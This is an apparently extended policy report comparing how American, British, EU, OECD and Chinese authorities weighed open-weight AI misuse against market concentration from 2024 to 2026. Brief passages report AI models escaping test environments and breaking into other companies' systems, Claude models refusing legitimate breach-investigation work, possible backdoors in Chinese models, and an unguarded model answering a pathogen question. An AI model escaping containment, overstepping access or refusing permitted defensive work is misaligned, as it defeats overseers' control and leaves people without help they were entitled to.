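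These figures matter to the two sides of the debate for different reasons. An attack that costs $1.19 to attempt worries anyone defending a network, but the same price lets a start-up offer a product that would lose money on a closed model. The reports use the prices to compare models. A government that cared as much about concentration as about misuse could publish them regularly, along with the number of companies that offer each model and the number of customers who switch.

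Monitoring could also include a count of the developers that keep an open-weight model close to the frontier. On Raschka's figures, a customer who could not use Moonshot AI's model and turned to Amazon's would have been 177 days behind the closed frontier instead of 93. An average lag would not reveal this dependence on one supplier, or whether that supplier was about to stop publishing its weights.

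## American decisions on open-weight models since the report

As far as the public record shows, the US government has not stopped anyone from publishing a model's weights since NTIA's July 2024 report. Its two attempts to control advanced models through export law, in January 2025 and June 2026, both concerned closed models. Officials published their reasons for leaving out open-weight models only the first time, and they named benefits and risks without measuring either.

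### The AI Diffusion rule

The first decision came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The bureau, which runs US export controls and, like NTIA, belongs to the Commerce Department, published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a license to send the most advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any other country.

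The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No existing model had reached that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could still store the weights of these models in most of the world if they met security standards. For most other recipients, the bureau would deny applications by default. The rule put no new limits on using a closed model through a programming interface.

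To justify the control, the bureau wrote that experts across the government agreed models of this size "will significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. A terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's abilities permanently and pass on copies.

That argument applies at least as strongly to weights that anyone can download, yet the bureau exempted them. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also determined that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products, such as translation tools, that the leading developers lacked the expertise to build. Governments could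 examine the models for dangers.

The bureau cited NTIA's report for the exemption and repeated its promise to keep monitoring. But NTIA had found only that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. Within six months, the bureau, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and its rule contains no new measurement that would explain the change.

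The bureau said little about market concentration in this reasoning. It mentioned small companies as makers of useful products, but did not argue that open weights would keep large developers from dominating the market.

### How the exemption worked

The bureau excluded every published model, whatever its size. It also released closed models from the control once an open-weight model had caught up with them:

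*a closed model needs a license if its training compute exceeds both 10²⁶ operations and the compute needed to match the best open-weight model*

A company that trains a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations needs a license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, which is not one of the partner countries, and will probably not get one. If a rival then publishes a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the company no longer needs a license, because the bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was openly available.

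This is sensible for a single model, but it writes into law a baseline for marginal risk that moves whenever a stronger open model is released. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could have lifted American controls on closed models by publishing the weights of a stronger model. Testers have since measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, and at those lags the rule would have protected each closed model for less than a year.

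A company could also fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result private without coming under the rule, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher.

The bureau justified the exemption by the state of technology in early 2025, but set no end date or condition that would end it. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations and published the next month would also have been exempt. A developer that could not get a license to send weights to one foreign bank could have published them to the whole world. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a license, so this was probably not a practical loophole, but the exemption still went well beyond the bureau's reasons for it.

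By law, the bureau had little choice about some of this. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the export regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, so an official who wanted to use those regulations to control open weights would first have to deal with that exclusion.

### The revoked order and the unfinished rescission

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. NTIA had already delivered its report, so its advice stood, but the revocation ended the order's requirement that developers of the largest models report safety test results to the government. It also removed the definition on which NTIA had based its review. Like the Diffusion rule, the order had used computing power as a stand-in for a model's ability, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. The rule therefore briefly continued an approach that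 the president had just abandoned.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, although many accounts treat the announcement as its end. The web version of the press release said that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version said "initiated". As of May 2026 the rule remained legally in effect but unenforced.

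The Commerce Department drafted a replacement rule but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The original rule's explanation for exempting open weights is therefore still the fullest the US government has published, although the next administration rejected the rule as a whole.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight models. The plan gives much the same reasons as NTIA did: independence for start-ups, privacy for businesses and agencies, and access for academics. The administration left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights but wanted the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

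Most of the measures concerned access to computing power, an upstream problem that published weights do not solve. The plan called for a market in which start-ups and academics could buy computing power without long contracts, and for further work on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the shared pool that NTIA had compared with Meta's spending. The plan also gave NTIA, which had assessed the risks of open models in 2024, the new task of bringing people together to promote them among small and medium-sized businesses.

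The plan's section on open models does not mention misuse. Elsewhere, the plan addresses misuse by asking CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and calling for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. This approach resembles NTIA's preference for measures that do not restrict model weights. But the administration did not say how much risk would change its support for openness, so the plan sets no clearer threshold than NTIA did.

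The administration also argued that open models could become global standards, so it was strategically important that the leading ones be American. This argument had been marginal in 2024.

### Export controls on two closed models

Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on June 3, 2026, requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require one company, Anthropic, to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

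Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. By the end of the month, Commerce had authorized access for specific trusted partners.

The Diffusion rule had deliberately not restricted access through a programming interface. Mayer Brown calls the extension of export controls to such access unprecedented. The extension also showed that a closed model can be recalled.

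For businesses that had built products on Fable, the same event was a good argument for open weights. NTIA's commenters had worried that a developer might cut off a start-up to protect its own sales. Fable's developer had no such motive, but its customers still lost the model overnight because a cabinet secretary sent the company a single letter. The government could not have cut them off this way from a model already running on their own machines.

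### The proposed curbs on Chinese models

In July 2026, senior officials reportedly debated how to respond to a wave of strong Chinese open-weight models led by Kimi K3. Everything known about the debate comes from unnamed officials and industry figures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a *New York Times* account based on more than half a dozen of them. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. Officials also discussed new Commerce Department rules.

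Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, publicly accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions because they feared that the two companies, both planning to go public, would use them to lock in their lead. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. The administration backed away from restrictions and turned to making American open models more competitive.

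If this account is right, concern about concentration helped defeat a restriction, but the companies that brought that concern to the White House had a great deal to gain. No official body seems to have estimated how a ban would affect prices or the number of suppliers.

Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the American government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. It was relying instead on limits on government purchases, while American companies made their closed models harder to copy.

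### The industry letter

As the public part of the campaign, NVIDIA and more than 250 other companies and organizations signed a letter dated July 24, 2026. They argued that open weights let users choose cheap models for simple jobs, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. They also claimed that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The events of June had provided a recent example, which the letter does not mention.

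The signatories conceded that releasing weights is irreversible and carries "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' in order to find and repair flaws. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

Nearly every large signatory would profit from that advice. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers for the same purpose. Meta and Mistral publish weights, Hugging Face hosts them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, which suits developers who train their models on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic did not sign the letter. OpenAI signed despite its reported lobbying against Chinese rivals, and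 told the *Times* that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework.

The letter's claim about dependence is sound, even though the industry has an interest in making it. But the letter contains no prices, market shares or counts of start-ups that open weights have helped. The industry has the best access to such figures, and NTIA had called for further study of competition two years earlier.

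Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work of investigating the breach, because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face finished the investigation with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The case shows that defenders, like attackers, can need a model without guardrails, though it is only one case and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version.

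The Brookings commentary also warns that dominance by a few closed providers would mean an "overconcentration of power", including the risk that those providers shape regulation to keep newcomers out. It is one of the few contributions to the 2026 debate to address the concentration of power as well as market concentration.

### The framework of August 4

On August 4, administration officials presented the testing framework to technology companies at the White House. As of September, they had not made it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The June order says the process for measuring models' hacking abilities will be classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework itself.

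Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* has the most detailed account of the framework, based on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies may submit a model for 30 days of government review before release. During that time they are to limit their own employees' access, store the model securely and log everyone who uses it. The text reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models that developers have already released.

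*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Mitchell's sources agreed that it existed but said officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models later. The exemption is fairly certain because three outlets reported it, although their sources may have attended the same meeting. The reason for it is much less certain. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the president the week before.

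The reported framework partly matches NTIA's advice, because NTIA also gave closed models priority for testing. But NTIA also wanted criteria for testing open-weight models before release, and the framework has none. A promise not to restrict open models after release is compatible with testing them beforehand.

The exemption also gives companies an odd incentive to plan an open-weight release, because doing so lets them avoid a month's review even if the model is as dangerous as one that would be reviewed.

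### MacCarthy's case for reviewing open models

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts much of the industry's case in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He thinks open models are vital to competition and calls banning them as a class a terrible idea. But he argues that the industry's campaign "overshot its mark", because the weakness of the case for a ban does not justify exempting open models from risk review.

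MacCarthy's clearest example is Meta's Muse Spark. An outside testing company misconfigured a security test of version 1.1, a closed model, which let the model get onto the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 would face. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's system.

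Opponents reply that safety controls on an open model are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic and received an answer, though this is not evidence that a novice could follow it. MacCarthy responds that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is his weakest point, because a closed developer can notice such attempts and block them.

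His argument does not depend on this point. A review is still useful if someone later removes a model's safeguards, because it can measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and so help decide whether to publish the model at all.

A more serious objection is that the companies with the most capable open-weight models would not take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Including open models would therefore mainly delay American ones, and the delay would hurt small developers most. The government could limit this harm by reviewing only open-weight models near the frontier, few of which come from small companies. MacCarthy proposes a stricter rule, under which every model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass a review before anyone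 could sell or offer it in the United States.

### How concern about China changed both sides

In 2024, NTIA worried that rival states would build American open-weight models into their armed forces. By 2026, the concern had shifted to Americans' use of Chinese models. In a letter to Lutnick on July 29, Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that these models could contain hidden backdoors and write less secure code for American users. He noted that defense contractors use a coding tool built on Kimi.

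Those are risks to the people who use a model, whereas misuse endangers everyone else. A rule that keeps Chinese models out of government contracts could reduce the risks to users, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who has downloaded the same weights. Participants in the 2026 debate often put both kinds of risk under "national security", which made evidence for one look like evidence for the other.

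Chinese releases also weaken the case for restricting American ones. By NTIA's marginal test, an American model adds little danger if Kimi K3 is free to download and about as capable. A restriction would also do more damage, because customers who lose an American open model can turn to a Chinese one. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The trend he describes is real, but the figure is hard to believe as a share of all start-ups and more plausible as a share of those that use open-weight models.

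The argument about concentration also changed. In 2024, the case for openness was that it freed users from dependence on a few suppliers. Cotton instead wants American open models to spread abroad, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies", so that foreign users depend on American suppliers. Open weights are a fairly weak way to do this, since a foreign user who has a copy can keep it, but the aim is to concentrate influence in one country.

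Restricting Chinese models would reduce competition in the United States by removing some of the cheapest rivals to American closed models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Chan was interpreting a secret document as an outsider, but his reading fits what officials did. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese developers a boost that the administration did not want.

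### Whether a ban could be enforced

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. There are several, and controls at each affect different people.

The earliest is the supply of chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against indirect access (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, need additional licenses. The rule could make the next Kimi model harder to train. It applies equally to models for medical research and models for hacking, and it does not affect weights that are already public.

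The government could next intervene with the developer, before it publishes a model. It can order an American company to wait, subject to the unsettled questions about free speech and published technology, but it has no such authority over the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Officials can still act against the companies that store and run a model after its weights are published. Skeptics such as the reporter Tony Peng say a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which makes guns harder to get even though it does not disarm every criminal.

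Whether a ban on hosting would prevent misuse depends largely on the model's size. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, more than ten of the largest gaming graphics cards can hold. An amateur would probably have to rent that hardware, and an American provider could refuse. A criminal group could buy it or rent it abroad, and the ban would barely hinder a state. An image generator with under a billion parameters fits on a laptop, so a ban on hosting would do little to stop abusive images, the misuse for which the evidence of harm was strongest.

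A ban would also heavily affect ordinary businesses, because they use the big cloud providers and obey the law. It could therefore remove most of a model's competitive benefit while leaving the model available to the most capable attackers. MacCarthy recognizes that foreign facilities are the real gap and wants an agreement with China to close it. Requiring reviews for access to the American market would, he argues, give the United States something to bargain with, but the exemption gives that up.

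### The accord and the bills in Congress

The administration has since added a voluntary accord on AI safety, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord carries no penalties, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. But the signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, and the auditors are to check the safety of each company's models. If that includes their open models, outsiders will examine models that the August framework leaves out.

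Congress has moved toward compulsory rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By December there were three more fully developed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

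Hashim and colleagues draw no line between open and closed models in their comparison, and the bills' main powers could apply to either. Their effects would differ, though:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Since a mistaken approval of open weights would be permanent, a cautious regulator might demand more evidence from developers who publish.
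- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and test models before deployment. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that publishes weights would need to know whether it is liable for what a stranger's altered copy does.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It would probably burden small open-weight developers least, but it gives the regulator less to enforce.

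Unlimited liability could end large open releases in the United States even if no official ever blocked one. Congress could avoid this by holding developers liable only for what they should have found in testing. Lawmakers who wanted to weigh concentration would also have to decide who pays for the reviews, since the cost could stop a start-up from publishing a model.

Timing is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by three to eight months. At that rate, they would match today's best closed models within eight months, less than halfway through the wait.

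## How other governments and international bodies weighed the same concerns

In February 2024, almost six months before NTIA published its report, a committee of the UK's House of Lords rejected a ban on open-weight models and asked the government to monitor them. European lawmakers went further that year and set legal requirements for the most powerful models, whether open or closed. China proposed export controls on AI in October 2026, with easier licensing for open-source technology. The two main international reviews set out evidence and left the decision to governments.

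### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) covers open models, market power and catastrophic risk together. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, but ran no tests of its own. As in Washington, many of those who gave evidence had money at stake. Google and Microsoft said they broadly supported openness but wanted more guardrails on powerful open models, while Stability AI stressed competition.

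The committee had something NTIA lacked, a scale for comparing harms. It took the scale from the government's National Risk Register:

| Level | Deaths | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

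The committee expected the most immediate security harms from language models to range from minor to moderate over the next three years. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which hit 30 percent of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million, would count as limited by cost alone. The committee thought a catastrophe unlikely in those three years but would not rule one out, partly because open models were spreading.

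The committee's evidence, much like NTIA's, was stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. The Internet Watch Foundation had found that people could download legal software and make child abuse images offline, where nobody could detect them. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, users of the forum 4chan reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded takedown notices. On biological weapons, the committee cited research in which language models identified dangerous pathogens and explained how to engineer them, but noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

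Much of this evidence concerned AI in general. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that the Russian campaign against the 2016 US election cost at least $10 million and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000. His estimate doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. The committee also wrote that some open models could be trained in six hours for a few hundred dollars. Its example, Koala, was a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, so the figure is for customizing an existing model rather than training one from scratch.

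The committee compared the risks of misuse and concentration more directly than NTIA did. It wrote in its summary that open models offer more competition but may spread dangerous abilities beyond control, while closed models offer more control but carry a greater risk of concentrated power. However, it used its scale only for security risks, even though the register has a column for economic damage where it could have entered an estimate of what a market dominated by closed models would cost British businesses.

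The committee also had a broader idea of concentration than NTIA did. It expected the winners of the AI race to have unprecedented power over commercial practices and access to information, and it worried about regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that favor them. This can happen through lobbying, or because officials know too little about the technology and rely on a few private experts. The committee suggested that officials measure how each new policy or technical standard affects competition, which is closer to an indicator of concentration than anything in NTIA's monitoring scheme.

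One of the committee's own recommendations shows how hard it is to keep company interests out of policy. The committee told the government to make market competition an explicit objective of AI policy, which is nearly what Ben Brooks of Stability AI had asked for when he called for "open innovation and competition in AI". The committee removed the part that would have favored his company, specifying that the objective did not mean backing open models over closed ones.

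The committee concluded that banning open models entirely would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It gave better support for the second claim, since the Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that companies would host many models overseas. It did not estimate what a ban would cost. Instead of a ban, it asked the body now called UK AISI to find ways of tracking models after release, to set expectations for their documentation, and to review how far developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. It wanted this work to address "cumulative impacts", so it recognised that small risks can add up.

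The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, and it asked UK AISI to publish some as an immediate priority.

### The British government's reply

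Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had told the committee that if open models could be frozen at their current abilities, the government would be "very much in favour" of them, but the next generation worried him. NTIA later made the same concern part of its method by asking what future releases would add.

In the government's formal response in April, the science secretary, Donelan (2024), agreed that open-source AI would promote competition and innovation, and promised that any rules for highly capable models would be targeted to spare valuable open-source work. She said the government would not legislate until it better understood the risks and possible remedies, although she expected that every country would eventually want binding requirements for the most capable systems. She did not take up the requests to track released models or to review which weights were safe to publish.

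On competition, Donelan pointed to a bill that would give the CMA new powers over digital markets. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, pressed again in May for an explicit competition objective, WiredGov reported. Donelan (2024) replied in a second letter that promoting competition in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. That plan was not specific to AI, so her answer fell short of the committee's request. She also reaffirmed her support for open-source AI "where it is safe to do so", but did not explain how officials would decide when it was safe.

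The Conservative government lost office that July. In November, Stowell urged the new government to avoid AI legislation that would limit open-source development, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. UK AISI's later measurements of hacking ability gave ministers some of the warning the committee had wanted, but more than two years after it asked.

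### The European Union's exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives developers of open-source general-purpose AI models lighter duties unless the models pose "systemic risk". To qualify, a developer must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a license that forbids commercial use or excludes companies with many users does not qualify, so Meta's Llama 2 license would not qualify.

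The main duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025, are as follows:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
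| Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers reasoned in the preamble to the EU AI Act that openly shared software and models can help research, innovation and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights and architecture has already been fairly transparent. They kept the duties on training data and copyright because published weights reveal little about the data or whether the developer respected copyright. The preamble describes the benefits of openness in general terms, without figures. It doesn't argue that open models are safe, or that they are needed to prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

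The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, because the transparency that justifies it does not prevent misuse. Knowing a model's architecture does not stop anyone from using the model to attack a hospital. According to the Act's preamble, systemic risk depends on a model's abilities and reach, and is also influenced by how the developer releases the model and whether its guardrails can be removed.

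The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be an exception. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American AI Diffusion rule, which did not apply to published weights.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the preamble, this notice is especially important for models planned for open release, because complying with the law may be harder after release.

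The other duties fit open-weight models less well. A developer can test and modify a model before publishing it, but cannot see how people use the copies they download, so it may learn of a serious incident from the news. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The Commission may order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are already published, the order would only stop those who obey it from distributing them further.

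The threshold also has the weakness of any measure based on size. A common rule of thumb for the computing used to train a language model is:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data*

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, so training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The extra training that turned this model into R1 added little. R1 could match OpenAI's o1 at reasoning but used only about a third of the computing needed to trigger the presumption, so the Commission would have to designate it individually to impose the heavier duties.

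The Act treats a model's popularity mainly as a source of risk. The Commission can consider how widely a model is used when deciding whether to designate it, and presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. An open-weight model that gave thousands of companies an alternative to a dominant supplier could therefore become more likely to face the heavier duties. The test is also hard to apply to open weights, since people can download them without registering with the developer.

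### The international reviews

The OECD wrote its 2025 primer to inform policy discussions and did not set a rule for releases. The primer used experimental data on the supply of models to describe trends, and gave examples of benefits and risks. It adopted the idea of marginal risks and benefits, but only as part of a "holistic" risk assessment, as the title of its chapter on the subject states. A holistic assessment can cover questions that NTIA's three conditions exclude, such as whether the total risk is acceptable.

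A later OECD paper makes the economic case for open weights but, unlike the primer, does not cover the risks, which the OECD left for future research. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper argues that running and adapting models locally can help governments protect sensitive data and depend less on outside providers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has more evidence on misuse than the primer. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They deliberately made no policy recommendations. They found that open-weight models bring significant research and commercial benefits, especially to people with fewer resources, but also carry much the same dangers that NTIA had identified.

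The experts did not weigh these risks against market concentration. The first edition, published in 2025, had a section on market concentration and the danger of many institutions depending on the same few systems. The second edition has a narrower scope, focused on emerging risks from advanced AI, and no such section. It covers the objection about accumulating risk in detail but has much less on what happens if a few companies keep the best models to themselves. This probably reflects the narrower scope rather than a judgment that market concentration had become less important.

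### China's combination of openness and control

China's government has encouraged open models while keeping the option of controlling them. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 called for international open-source communities and lower barriers to using AI. It also called for safety guidelines for those communities and limited its support for free exchange to non-sensitive technology.

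By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were considering which technology to treat as sensitive. CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release.

The Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is almost the reverse of the American order to Anthropic in June 2026, which covered online access.

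The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The simplified license matters more for future models, because even an easy application could let officials refuse or delay a release. How much control this gives them depends on the final rules and on which models count as restricted. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

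The Commerce Ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It has not published a review like NTIA's, which weighed evidence of misuse against the benefits of competition. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether officials had refused a license because a model was dangerous or because it was too valuable to share with rivals.

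### Dependence on foreign AI

For countries that build few advanced models of their own, concentration is often a problem of foreign policy as well as of competition. A market can look competitive when companies are counted separately even though a single government could restrict most of them. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

*index = sum of the squared market shares, in percent*

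Suppose ten developers, seven Chinese and three American, each supply 10 percent of the models used in some country. The concentration index, which sums the squares of market shares, is 10 × 10² = 1,000 if each company is counted separately. That is well below the 1,800 above which American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. The index rises to 70² + 30² = 5,800 if the companies are grouped by the government that controls their exports. A competition authority could therefore find the market healthy while a foreign minister saw a serious dependence.

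CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses this problem after the October draft, which it describes as a potential shift in China's longstanding support for open-weight models. Many governments have a stake in the outcome. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Developers built 17 from scratch, adapted existing open-weight models for 19, and did both for four. So 23 of the 40, or 58 percent, relied at least partly on weights others had published.

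Those counts show that many governments rely on open weights to build a national model at all, which supports the finding that published weights help people who build on them. The counts do not show how many of the borrowed models were Chinese, or how good the results were.

Others see the free models as a source of dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to the way Huawei sold telecommunications equipment. In Sharma's account, China gives the weights away, sells the products and services around them, and profits from the resulting dependence. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that Europe will only replace one dependency with another if it uncritically adopts Chinese open-weight models to escape American closed ones.

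But the two kinds of dependence differ in severity. Anthropic's foreign customers lost its models overnight in June 2026, while a ministry that had downloaded Qwen would keep its copy even if Beijing stopped new open releases. Sharma's argument implies that the ministry would have less protection if it ran Qwen on a Chinese company's cloud or relied on that company for support. A government that wants open weights to make it independent therefore also has to pay for computers and for staff to maintain the model.

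The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee worried that the country would become strategically dependent on overseas firms, and asked the government to explore building its own language model. Donelan replied that this was unsuitable and perhaps not feasible while the market was changing so fast. The government would instead improve open models for its own use, and had committed £1.5 billion to computing infrastructure in 2023. These two measures address both parts of the problem, although £1.5 billion was only about a quarter of NTIA's low estimate of the cost of Meta's chips.

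### How the conclusions compare

| Body | Main evidence | How it set misuse against concentration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords committee | Witnesses, written evidence and published research | Named both as serious, but scored only security risks | No ban; monitor models and require tests for the riskiest |
| UK government, 2024 | Advice from experts and the committee's report | Promised to protect competition and open-source work while reducing risk | Monitor first; binding rules later |
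| European Union | General arguments in the Act's preamble; computing power as a sign of ability | Lighter duties for growth and innovation, withdrawn when risk is high | Duties above a threshold |
| OECD primer | Data on model supply, with examples of benefits and risks | Described both sides | Left open |
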